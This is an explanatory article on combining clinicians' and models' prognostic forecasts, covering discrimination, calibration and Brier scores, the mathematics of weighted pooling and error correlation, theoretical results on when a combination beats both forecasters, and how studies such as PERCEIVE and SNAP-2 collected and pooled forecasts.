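# Combining clinicians' and models' prognoses: when the combination beats both

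## Clinicians' forecasts, models' forecasts and how both are scored

A prognosis is a forecast of whether a patient will die, recover or get worse, and how soon. Doctors and nurses make these forecasts from training and experience. Statistical models also produce them, and these range from point scores that a nurse can add up on paper to machine-learning systems trained on millions of hospital records and, more recently, language models. A seriously ill patient may have two forecasts, one from a clinician and one from a model. Researchers have tried several ways of combining the two, and the combination is sometimes more accurate than either alone.

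Suppose a 70-year-old man with pneumonia and septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, is on a ventilator in intensive care. His doctor puts his risk of dying in hospital at 70%, and a model puts it at 40%. These numbers are invented, but doctors differ among themselves by more than that. In *Results from the national sepsis practice survey*, O'Brien, Aberegg and colleagues (2009) mailed written descriptions of similar patients to American critical care specialists. For a 70-year-old of normal weight with no other disease, the median estimate was 46%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 15% to 74%. A family deciding whether to continue ventilation could therefore hear very different estimates depending on which doctor was on duty, and it would still be unclear whether they should be given the doctor's estimate, the model's, or something in between.

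### What each forecaster knows

A model works from recorded data. The standard intensive care scores, such as APACHE II and SAPS 3, use physiological measurements, the admission diagnosis and chronic conditions. A model's great advantage is consistency, since it always gives two patients with the same entries the same risk. Doctors are much less consistent. O'Brien and colleagues described patients who all had the same APACHE II score and the same failing organs, yet a typical doctor's highest and lowest estimates were 25 percentage points apart. Some of the spread was reasonable, because the patients differed in age and some had early lung cancer. But obesity alone added about four points, and earlier research had not consistently linked obesity to worse outcomes.

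A clinician at the bedside can learn things about a patient that a model may not have. *ICU physicians' and internists' survival predictions for patients evaluated for admission* lists what doctors consider when evaluating patients for intensive care, including how well the patient functioned before the illness and what the patient wants. Both help predict survival. Frailty, for example, is a general decline across several organs and systems. *Multidisciplinary prognostic accuracy in severe frailty* cites work by Clegg and colleagues in which severely frail people had more than four times the one-year mortality of people who were not frail. A model can use frailty only if someone has assessed it and entered it. A man who has told his family that he does not want weeks on a ventilator is also more likely to die in hospital, but blood tests will not show that preference.

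The clinician also knows the treatment plan and often writes it, so the patient's outcome depends partly on what the forecaster does next. A doctor who expects a patient to die may withdraw the support that was keeping the patient alive. In the sepsis survey, each 10-point rise in a doctor's estimate of mortality was associated with 29% higher odds of recommending limits on treatment, such as an order not to attempt resuscitation.

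Hospital records are full of clinicians' decisions, and a model can learn from those as well as from the patient's physiology. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, give the example of white blood cell counts. Patients with an abnormal count had better three-year survival, on average, than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual hour. A blood test in the middle of the night usually means that a doctor was worried. To test how much a model could predict from such decisions, the team trained one on 43 million American hospital admissions, using demographic and admission details and a list of the hospital's first-day charges. Without test results or vital signs, the model still scored 0.89 for predicting death in hospital, on a scale of ranking ability where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A published model with access to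 full records had scored 0.95, although on different hospitals and patients. A model's forecast may therefore partly repeat the clinicians' own suspicions, which leaves less to gain from combining it with theirs.

### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book reviewing about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. In every study the formula did as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later counted 136 studies, on subjects from medical prognosis to parole. The formula won clearly in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinician won in 8. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the formula's data and more, and in none did the formula have more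 than they did, so the 64 ties are less favorable to the clinicians than they appear. Doctors may do better in intensive care, where earlier research had found physicians more accurate than scoring systems.

Meehl did allow for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. You should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is decisive and too rare for anyone to have built into it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this into a formal condition that the human must be right and the algorithm wrong in some cases, both among people who have the disease and among people who do not. This is a weak requirement that almost any clinician will meet. It is harder to recognise which facts really justify overriding the model. A doctor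 who overrides it ten times and is right twice has made the forecasts worse overall.

Grove and Meehl criticized colleagues who said they "use both" methods. They argued that when the clinician and the formula disagree about a patient, somebody still has to specify how the facts become one prediction. This is a fair objection to clinicians who don't say how they combine the two. It does not apply to a fixed rule that combines, for example, a doctor's forecast of 70% and a model's forecast of 40% into one number, because such a rule is itself a formula with the clinician's forecast as one of its inputs.

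### Three ways to combine two forecasts

*Pooling* is that kind of fixed rule. The clinician and the model make their forecasts separately, and a formula combines them without any discussion. A simple average would give the man with pneumonia a risk of 55%. Other rules give one forecaster more weight, or first correct the forecasts of one who habitually overestimates.

In *assisted judgement*, the doctor sees the model's 40% and then gives the final forecast. That forecast could be 65%, 40% or 70% again, or even 80% if the model's figure reminds the doctor of something the model left out. The human makes the final judgement in more than 95% of the systems that *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed, and this is what most people mean by a doctor "using" AI.

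*Routing* assigns each patient to one forecaster. A rule might send patients with common conditions to the model and those with unusual ones to the doctor. The man's predicted risk would then be either 70% or 40%.

People often call all of these arrangements human-AI collaboration, which causes a lot of confusion because we can learn little about one from evidence about another. If doctors who see a risk score forecast no better than doctors who don't, the score may be useless, or the doctors may have ignored it. If they ignored it, averaging their forecasts with the model's might still have worked very well. An average can also do worse than a doctor with the final word, because a pool with fixed weights applies them to every patient, including the one with the broken leg, whereas the doctor can disregard the model's forecast.

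The doctor has to give a forecast before seeing the model's 40%. Otherwise there is no separate clinician forecast to pool with the model's, and no way to tell how the model's figure affected the doctor's judgement. The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed dealt with this by having clinicians commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's output, then decide again.

### Scoring the forecasts

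One patient's outcome cannot show whether the model or the doctor was right. If the man survives, that is consistent with both the model's 40% risk of death and the doctor's 70%, which still left him a 30% chance of survival. Comparing forecasters requires a group of patients whose outcomes are known. Here are five, also invented, with the man as patient D.

| Patient | Outcome | Doctor's forecast of death | Model's forecast of death |
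|---|---|---|---|
| A | died | 95% | 75% |
| B | died | 90% | 35% |
| C | survived | 80% | 30% |
| D | survived | 70% | 40% |
| E | survived | 65% | 20% |

*Discrimination* is the ability to rank patients. We measure it by pairing each patient who died with each who survived, which makes six pairs here, and counting how often the one who died had the higher forecast. The doctor ordered all six pairs correctly, and the model ordered five, because it put B, who died, below D, who lived. The share of correctly ordered pairs, with ties counting as half, is the c-statistic. For yes-or-no outcomes it equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the name most papers use. The doctor's AUROC is 1.0 and the model's is 0.83.

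*Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk of death will die. Five patients are far too few to check that. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019, *Calibration*) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for a precise calibration curve. But even with five patients, we can compare the average forecast with the death rate. Two of the five died, so the model's average forecast of 40% matches the death rate. The doctor's average forecast was 80%, equivalent to expecting four deaths instead of two.

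So this doctor ranks patients perfectly but is badly calibrated, and the AUROC does not reflect the poor calibration because it depends only on order. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but surgeons following the new figures would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation that cancer requires.

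Researchers tested two models of heart disease risk on two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

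The *Brier score* takes in both properties. For each patient, take the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Square the gap, then average over all the patients:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

For patient D the doctor's penalty is 0.70² = 0.49 and the model's is 0.40² = 0.16. Over all five patients the doctor scores 0.313 and the model 0.155, where lower is better. A forecaster who knew only the overall death rate and gave everybody 40% would score 0.24, which is better than the doctor's score even though the doctor ranked the patients perfectly.

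This does not mean that the doctor's forecasts are worthless. Subtract 40 points from each of them and the ranking stays perfect, while the Brier score falls to 0.153, a shade better than the model's. The doctor had good information and expressed it on the wrong scale. (Choosing the correction after seeing the outcomes is cheating, of course. A real study has to learn it from other patients.)

Brier scores depend on how common the outcome is. A forecast that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 where half the patients die and 0.09 where one in ten does, so Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same patients. Calculating a Brier score also requires a probability, and clinicians often give a length of time ("weeks") or a category ("likely to die") instead.

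The other, more troubling caution is that a forecast can influence the outcome it is scored against. If the doctor's 70% leads the team to withdraw the ventilator and the man dies, the forecast will look like a good one. The same can happen with models' forecasts when they guide treatment, and van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after hospitals adopt it and still harm patients. An accuracy score only compares forecasts with what happened, so it cannot show whether a patient would have lived under a different forecast.

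### Beating both, or only beating the clinician

Averaging the two columns of the table gives pooled forecasts of 85%, 62.5%, 55%, 55% and 42.5% for patients A to E, with a Brier score of 0.190. That is much better than the doctor's 0.313 but worse than the model's 0.155, so the model alone would have been the better choice for anyone who cared only about accuracy.

Researchers call the improvement over the unaided human *augmentation*. *Beating both* is the harder test, in which the combination has to do better than the clinician alone and better than the model alone. Some papers call this synergy and others complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it by a simple inequality, in which L stands for the error of each party on the same set of cases:

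L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

In a published result, it is easy to miss whether a combination beat both the clinicians and the AI or only the clinicians. In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, medical professionals reading heart tracings were right 59% of the time alone and 66% with help from a simulated AI, but the AI's own answers were right 70% of the time. In another, orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures were right 79% of the time alone, a real AI system was right 78% of the time, and the orthopaedists with the AI beat both at 88%. These were small studies of diagnosis, where the answer already exists when the doctor looks, so they are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in prognosis. Many experiments cannot show whether the combination beat both, because nobody measured the AI on its own. That figure was available for only 171 of the 1,955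 results that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected in *AutoAnalysis*.

Beating both is still only a relative standard. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a poor clinician and a poor model can meet it by being slightly less bad together, and that it ignores the extra time and effort the combination takes. Augmentation may also be all that a hospital can aim for, if the law or its own rules require a doctor to make the final forecast. But the usual argument for combining forecasts is that the combination is better than either forecast alone, which can be tested only by comparing it with both.

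The five patients also show that correcting the doctor's forecasts before averaging them with the model's can determine whether the average beats both. With the 40 points subtracted from the doctor's forecasts first, the average has a Brier score of 0.150, against 0.153 for the corrected doctor and 0.155 for the model. The margin is tiny, and the patients are imaginary.

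## When a pool of two forecasts can beat the better one

For the five patients, the average beat both forecasters only narrowly, even after the doctor's forecasts had been corrected. How much a pool can gain depends mostly on how much larger the worse forecaster's errors are and how strongly the two sets of errors correlate.

### The error of a weighted average

We assume for now that both forecasters are unbiased, meaning that each one's errors (forecast minus truth) average zero over many patients. The standard deviations of the clinician's and the model's errors, σ_C and σ_M, measure how far each typically misses, and their squares are the error variances. The error correlation ρ is 1 if one's errors are a fixed positive multiple of the other's, and 0 if the errors have no linear relation. It is negative if the clinician tends to be too high on the patients for whom the model is too low.

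A pool that gives the clinician a weight w and the model the remaining 1 − w has an error of w × (clinician's error) + (1 − w) × (model's error). Squaring that and averaging over patients gives the pool's error variance, which is the starting point for Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues in *The forecast combination puzzle*:

Variance of pool = w²σ_C² + (1 − w)²σ_M² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Cσ_M

Pooling helps because the weights are squared. When w is one half, each forecaster's variance is multiplied by a quarter. The last term adds to the pool's variance whenever the errors are positively correlated.

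Suppose the model is the better forecaster, and let r be the clinician's error size divided by the model's, so that r is at least 1. (If the clinician is better, swap the names.) With equal weights, the pool's variance is (r² + 1 + 2ρr)/4 times the model's. The plain average therefore beats the model only if

r² + 2ρr < 3

If the clinician's and the model's errors are uncorrelated, the average of the two forecasts will be more accurate than the model alone as long as the clinician's errors are less than 1.73 times as large as the model's. That limit falls quickly as the errors become more correlated.

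| Error correlation ρ | Plain average beats the model if r is below | Clinician deserves some positive weight if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

The last column allows for unequal weights. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits Bates and Granger with finding the weight that minimises the variance, in 1969. In the present notation, the best weight on the clinician is

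w* = (1 − ρr) / (1 + r² − 2ρr)

The clinician's best weight is zero when ρ = 1/r. The clinician's errors are then the model's errors plus unrelated noise, as if the clinician had copied the model's figure and added a random number to it. If ρ is higher, the best weight is negative, and the pooled forecast should move away from the clinician's. This is mathematically sound, but few hospitals would want a rule that lowers a patient's forecast risk when the doctor's estimate of it rises.

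If a model typically misses a patient's true risk by 10 percentage points and a clinician by 15, the ratio of their errors, r, is 1.5, and their error variances are 100 and 225. With an error correlation of 0.5, equal weights give a variance of 118.75, which is 19% worse than the model alone. The best weight on the clinician is 0.25/1.75, or 14%. It lowers the variance to 96.4, an improvement of under 4% over the model alone, and reduces the typical miss from 10 points to 9.8. For the man with pneumonia, the doctor's forecast was 70% and the model's forecast was 40%, so the pooled forecast would be 44%, compared with 55% for a plain average.

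Even that small gain depends on knowing the right weight. Hospitals have to estimate it from earlier patients, and Claeskens and colleagues show that this adds error. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, the added error variance is the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Here that difference has a variance of 175, so a standard error of 14 percentage points on the weight is enough to cancel the gain.

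When the outcome is death or survival, unexpected outcomes push ρ up. If a patient whom everybody expected to live dies, both forecasters are far off in the same direction. In the five-patient example, ρ is 0.94 for the model and the corrected doctor. Such a high ρ does not rule out a gain from averaging, because the same unexpected outcomes also make the two error sizes more alike. These effects cancel exactly in the inequality, which gives the same answer whether we measure errors against outcomes or against the patients' true risks. At a ρ of 0.94, a plain average beats the better forecast only if r is below 1.03, and in the example the larger error was 1.01 times the smaller.

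### What bias changes

A forecaster's mean squared error is the error variance plus the square of the bias, which is the average error. A pool's bias is the weighted average of its members' biases. Before the correction, the doctor's forecasts were 40 percentage points too high on average and the model's were unbiased, so the plain average was 20 points too high. This bias adds 0.04, the square of 0.20, to the Brier score. That is the entire difference between the corrected average, which scored 0.150 and beat both forecasters, and the uncorrected average, which scored 0.190 and did much worse than the model.

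Pooling can help when the two forecasts are biased in opposite directions. If the doctor is 10 points too pessimistic and the model 10 points too optimistic, a plain average removes both biases, and it may then beat each of them even if their errors are otherwise identical. If both are too pessimistic, no weight between 0 and 1 removes the bias. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, adds a constant to the pool to correct this, just as subtracting 40 points corrected the doctor's forecasts. But a constant corrects only the average error, so it doesn't help when a doctor's forecasts are too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones.

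### Where error correlation comes from

According to Elliott, forecasters' errors correlate because nobody can foresee some events and because forecasters tend to look at similar information. Among 1,229 pairs of professional forecasters of American economic growth, Elliott found only one with negatively correlated errors and few with a correlation below 0.4. Both reasons apply in hospitals. Neither the doctor nor the model can predict a stroke on the fifth day, and both usually use the same blood results.

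The correlation between human and model errors can vary widely between tasks. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The error correlation was 0.96 on questions drawn from data series and prediction markets, but only 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation on the social science questions to −0.34. It also raised the model's own mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351, yet the error of the pool with the human forecasts fell slightly, from 0.00510 to 0.00490. This shows that a less accurate model can improve a pool more than a more accurate one, but these were not clinical forecasts, so the figures are no guide to ρ in intensive care.

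Medicine has a further source of correlation, because a model can learn from what clinicians do. In their study of admissions to 973 American hospitals, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues separated data produced by clinicians' decisions, such as an order for a non-routine test, from measurements of the patient's body, such as the test's result. Their model used first-day charges, which would show that someone had ordered a troponin test, which doctors use when they suspect a heart attack, but not what the test found.

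The model also came fairly close to full-record models on outcomes other than death. Its AUROC was 0.82 against their 0.86 for predicting a stay of a week or longer, and 0.71 against 0.77 for readmission within 30 days. It did this with less data. For a patient admitted at 11.30 at night, it had half an hour of data, while the full-record models had 24 hours.

So clinicians' actions are enough to produce most of the ranking ability of a full-record model. The full-record models may not rely on those actions, since they could reach a similar ranking through blood results and vital signs. The study also had no clinician forecasts, so it could not measure ρ. But it is plausible that the models do learn from clinicians' actions, and this matters for pooling. If a doctor wrongly suspects a dangerous condition and orders tests for it, the doctor's forecast will be too high, and so will the forecast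 of a model that has learned to treat those orders as a bad sign. Averaging the two then counts the same suspicion twice. If the test comes back normal, the doctor may drop the suspicion while the model still treats the order as a bad sign. This makes their errors less alike, but only by making the model worse.

Researchers have seen something like this in a model that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that when researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model gave higher risk scores to just 53% of the patients who developed sepsis, barely better than chance. Developers can reduce this dependence. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues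 (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

### Fixed weights and types of patient

According to the variance formula, a pool with a fixed weight can beat both forecasters. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that a fixed weight never can. The two results are compatible because Donahue and colleagues apply weights to the forecasters' losses, or sizes of error, while a pool applies them to the forecasts. They sort cases into types and give the human and the algorithm an average loss on each type. They assume that the combination's loss on a type depends only on those two losses and lies between them.

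Suppose a patient's true risk is 50%, the doctor predicts 60% and the model predicts 40%. Their average is exactly right, so its loss is lower than either of theirs. The assumption that the combined loss lies between the two forecasters' losses rules this case out. If errors cannot cancel within a type, the combination can beat both forecasters only by giving more weight to the better one for each type, which a constant weight does not do. For the same reason, Donahue and colleagues' combination cannot beat both if one forecaster is at least as good as the other on every type, or if neither forecaster's loss varies between types.

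They also show when it can. In one of their examples, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and there are two equally common types of patient. The doctors' loss is 1.15 on one type and 0.35 on the other, and the algorithm's is 0.2 and 0.8. If the doctors have a weight of 25% on the type they find hard and 75% on the other, the combined loss averages 0.45, against 0.75 for the doctors and 0.5 for the algorithm. The general condition, when the algorithm has the lower average loss, is

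(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h)

H and A are the average losses of the human and the algorithm, h and a are their losses on a given type, and w is the weight on the human for that type. The covariance on the right is large when the human gets more weight on the types where the algorithm does badly relative to the human. In the example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the combination improves on the algorithm by 0.05. With the same weights but less varied losses (1 and 0.5 for the doctors, 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm), the right side falls to 0.1 and the combination does worse than the algorithm.

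The combination can beat both forecasters even if both do worse on the same type of patient, provided that the gap between them varies enough across types. Although the combination does better overall, under these assumptions at least one type of patient gets worse forecasts than the human alone would have given. In the example, the loss on the doctors' easier type is 0.35 for the doctors alone and 0.46 for the combination.

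### The "no free lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study which rules for combining forecasts never do worse than the *least* accurate forecaster. They assume that each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, that the rule turns the probabilities into a yes-or-no prediction without randomness, and that whoever writes the rule has no data on how the forecasts and the outcome are related. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Apart from a technicality about forecasts of exactly 50%, the only such rules always follow the same forecaster, except where another gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

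The proof builds groups of patients on which a given rule fails. Here are 24 invented patients, constructed the same way so that a plain average fails.

| Patients | Outcome | Clinician | Model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | survived | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 3 | survived | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 7 | died | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 7 | died | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| 2 | died | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | died | 40% | 100% | 70% |

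Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Of the ten patients the clinician gave a 70% chance of dying, seven died, and of the five given 40%, two died. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of death, the clinician and the model are each correct for 19 patients. Their average is correct for only 18, because it predicts death for all six survivors. Using whichever forecast is further from 50% for each patient also gives 18 correct predictions.

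Calibration doesn't protect against this because each forecaster is calibrated separately. Seven in ten of the patients to whom the clinician gave a 70% risk of death died, but among them, none to whom the model gave 40% did. Anyone with past data on both forecasts could have seen this, and a rule that predicts survival whenever the forecasts are 70% and 40% is right for all 24 patients. Peng and colleagues conclude that a combination needs either this kind of joint data or independent forecasters, and nobody can guarantee that a human and an algorithm are independent. The exception for certainty also works here, since following the clinician except where the model gives 100% is right for 21 patients, though real forecasters who say 100% are sometimes wrong.

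The theorem applies to yes-or-no predictions. A pool that only has to produce a good probability can beat both forecasters. On the same 24 patients, the average has a Brier score of 0.104, while the clinician and the model each score 0.138. Peng and colleagues point out that under squared error a plain average is never worse than the worse forecaster. It can be worse than the better one, as the 19% loss in the worked case showed.

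Byun and Wilder consider someone who knows how accurate their own forecasts are and how those forecasts relate to the AI's, but has only a lower limit on how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth. In their basic model, errors are normally distributed and forecasts are scored by squared error. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person is certain to improve on their own forecast by giving the AI's a small weight. If the errors are positively correlated, improvement is guaranteed only if the AI's forecasts are informative enough, and the person's own noisy enough, to offset the correlation. The guarantee is only of augmentation, since the AI alone might do better than the combination.

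### Correcting each other's errors

Campagner and colleagues also study yes-or-no answers, but they let the final answer depend on anything about the case, including a clinician's judgement of whether to trust the AI this time. Their central theorem assumes that when the clinician and the AI agree, the final answer is the one they share. The final answers then beat both parties if and only if two conditions hold:

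- *Human Correction*: when the final answer sides with the clinician against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time.
- *Algorithmic Correction*: when it sides with the AI against the clinician, the clinician is wrong more than half the time.

If the AI is more accurate, Human Correction is enough, because Algorithmic Correction follows from it. If the clinician is more accurate, Algorithmic Correction is enough.

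The proof is little more than counting, and it doesn't assume calibration or independent errors. The final answers differ from the AI's only where they match the clinician's instead, so they beat the AI exactly when those differences are right more often than wrong. A similar condition applies to pooling probabilities. The pool moves the model's forecast part of the way towards the clinician's, and a small move reduces the squared error only if the clinician's forecast tends to be on the same side of the model's as the truth. For unbiased forecasters, this condition is ρ < 1/r.

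In the heart-tracing study, readers improved with a simulated AI but still fell short of it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 173 times and were right 71 times. They switched to the AI's answer 83 times and were right 71 times. Algorithmic Correction held, but Human Correction failed. In four of the seven clinical studies the combination did not beat both, and Human Correction failed in all four. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". In a study of colonoscopy videos, the endoscopists were more accurate than the AI, at 77% against 73%. They switched to the AI's answer 1,367 times and were right 827 times, and their final accuracy was 80%.

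Clinicians sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has confirmed. In the spinal-fracture study, the orthopaedists abandoned 16 correct answers and 10 wrong ones that they had shared with the AI, a net loss of six. A more general theorem by Campagner and colleagues covers such cases. The combination beats both parties if the net gain from settling disagreements, measured against each party in turn, exceeds the net loss from overturning agreements. The orthopaedists' net gain was 36 answers measured against the AI and 33 against their own first answers, so they beat both comfortably.

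## How to collect the forecasts and fit a pooling rule

To pool forecasts, a hospital has to record the clinician's and the model's forecasts for a large group of patients, wait for the outcomes, fit a rule, and then test it on different patients. Fitting the rule takes a few lines of code, but recording the forecasts needs more care because clinicians can't make a genuine forecast once they know the outcome.

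### Collecting the forecasts

The clinician and the model have to predict the same event by the same date. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' unaided forecasts. In two of them, researchers asked for a risk of death without giving a time frame. In one of those two, which followed 5,099 heart-surgery patients, the surgeons' average forecast was 1.64 times the death rate at 30 days, 0.76 times the rate at one year and 0.29 times the rate at five years. The surgeons therefore overestimated the risk of death if they meant within 30 days, but underestimated it if they meant within one or five years.

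The clinician should also give a number. PERCEIVE, an international study of leg amputations, is a good example. Before each operation, surgeons and anaesthetists marked the patient's risk of death on a line from 0 to 100% or stated it as a percentage (Gwilym, Pallmann and colleagues, 2024, *Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*). Several clinicians could forecast for the same patient, but each did so independently, and only if they knew the patient well enough to make such a forecast in ordinary practice.

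A pooling rule fitted to one group of clinicians' forecasts may not suit another's, because accuracy can vary with seniority. In PERCEIVE, consultants (senior specialists) ranked patients by 30-day risk better than trainees did, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.70. But in another study that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the most junior surgeons predicted complications best and consultants worst.

Clinicians have to record their forecasts before they see the model's. If a clinician privately estimates 70%, sees the model's 40% and then reports 60%, the pool will count the model's forecast twice.

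### Choosing a rule

The plain average needs no past data, and it can beat both forecasters if their errors are similar in size and not too closely correlated. Its typical fault is underconfidence. Suppose half of all patients with some condition die, and the doctor and the model each give one patient an 80% risk based on separate evidence. Each piece of evidence favours death by 4 to 1, so together they favour it by 16 to 1, which is a risk of 94%, but the average is still 80%. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves in general that averaging well-calibrated forecasts with fixed weights produces an underconfident pool, and that the underconfidence grows as the forecasters disagree more. *Forecast combinations* notes that the same effect can improve calibration if the individual forecasters are overconfident.

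The main alternative is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the man with pneumonia, the doctor's 70% has log-odds of 0.85 and the model's 40% has log-odds of −0.41. The average is 0.22, which converts back to 55.5%, close to the plain average of 55%. The two rules differ much more when one forecast is close to 0 or 100%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.1% and 50%. The plain average is about 25%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 3%. If both forecasters are calibrated, 3% is the more sensible answer, because a calibrated forecaster needs very strong evidence to say 0.1%, while 50% may reflect no evidence.

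If the 0.1% comes from a doctor who is merely overconfident, the log-odds average will be badly wrong. A forecast of exactly 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so it sets the pooled forecast to 0% regardless of the other forecast. Clinicians do sometimes say 0% or 100%, so anyone using this rule has to limit the forecasts to a range, for example 1% to 99%.

Averaging log-odds does not correct underconfidence either, since two forecasts of 80% still average to 80%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a case where the rule is exactly right. If two forecasters have separate evidence and both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, averaging halves each one's log-odds, which removes the exaggeration, and adds the results. Two forecasters whose evidence justifies 80% would then both report 94%, and their average of 94% would be correct.

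Clinicians can come close to that degree of exaggeration. In PERCEIVE, Gwilym and colleagues found a calibration slope of 0.549 for clinicians' forecasts of death within a year, which means that differences in log-odds between patients should have been only about 55% as large as the clinicians made them. But the two best statistical tools in the study had slopes of 1.04 and 0.93, so they hardly exaggerated at all. With one overconfident forecaster and one calibrated one, neither kind of average is right, and the remedy is to fit the weights:

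log-odds of pool = a + b × (clinician's log-odds) + c × (model's log-odds)

Fitting this logistic regression means finding the values of a, b and c that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. The constant a corrects a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. The weights b and c can shrink an overconfident forecaster's probabilities towards 50%, and they can add up to more than 1 when the clinician and the model have separate evidence. Setting a to 0 and both weights to one half gives the log-odds average. Raising both weights to 1 turns the two forecasts of 80% into a combined forecast of 94%.

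The regression needs past patients with both forecasts and a known outcome, including enough deaths to estimate the weights reliably, and it works only as long as new patients and clinicians resemble the old ones. Some rules fall between simple averaging and regression, such as the beta-transformed pool that *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes. It takes a weighted average of the forecasts, then uses an adjustable curve to move that average closer to 0% or 100%. One setting of the curve turns 80% into 90% and 20% into 10%. The settings have to come from past data, so this rule has the same main difficulty as regression.

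Some hospitals want a yes-or-no alarm rather than a probability. An "or" rule raises the alarm if either forecaster flags the patient as high-risk, and an "and" rule raises it only if both do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will die, and that the clinician and the model each flag 80% of those who die and 20% of those who survive. Each forecaster alone then flags 80 of the patients who die, with 180 false alarms. If their mistakes are unrelated, the "or" rule flags 96 of the patients who die, with 324 false alarms, and the "and" rule flags 64, with 36 false alarms. If they always make the same mistakes, both rules give the same results as either forecaster alone.

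These rules need only a threshold for each forecaster, but they ignore how far a forecast is from that threshold. If the threshold is 20%, they treat a patient at 21% the same as a patient at 95%. Their results are also easy to overstate. Lowering a single forecaster's threshold also identifies more of the patients who die, at the expense of more false alarms, so an "or" rule has beaten both forecasters only if it identifies more of those patients than either could with the same number of false alarms.

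Forecasts of survival time can also be pooled by averaging the times at each quantile. If the doctor gives a patient an even chance of living beyond two months and the model gives an even chance of living beyond six, the pooled median is four months. Averaging the probabilities would instead produce a wide distribution covering both forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective* shows that averaging the times is less underconfident than averaging the probabilities, although it does not give perfect calibration.

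### A worked case: SNAP-2

In *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020) fitted a pooling rule to data from surgical patients and published its coefficients. Their study, SNAP-2, covered one week of inpatient surgery in 2017 at 274 hospitals in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Of its 22,631 patients, 317 (1.4%) died in hospital within 30 days.

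Before each operation, the patient's care team estimated the risk of death within 30 days by choosing one of six ranges, from under 1% to over 50%. The question did not mention the place of death, but the study counted only deaths in hospital. A patient who went home on the third day and died there on the twentieth counted as a survivor, so even accurate estimates would have seemed slightly too high.

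The model forecast came from the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), which gives a percentage risk from six facts known before surgery. They are the patient's age, whether the patient has cancer, the urgency, severity and type of the operation, and the ASA grade, a clinician's rating of the patient's general health. Because it uses the ASA grade, SORT already includes some of the clinical judgement behind the forecasts it is supposed to complement.

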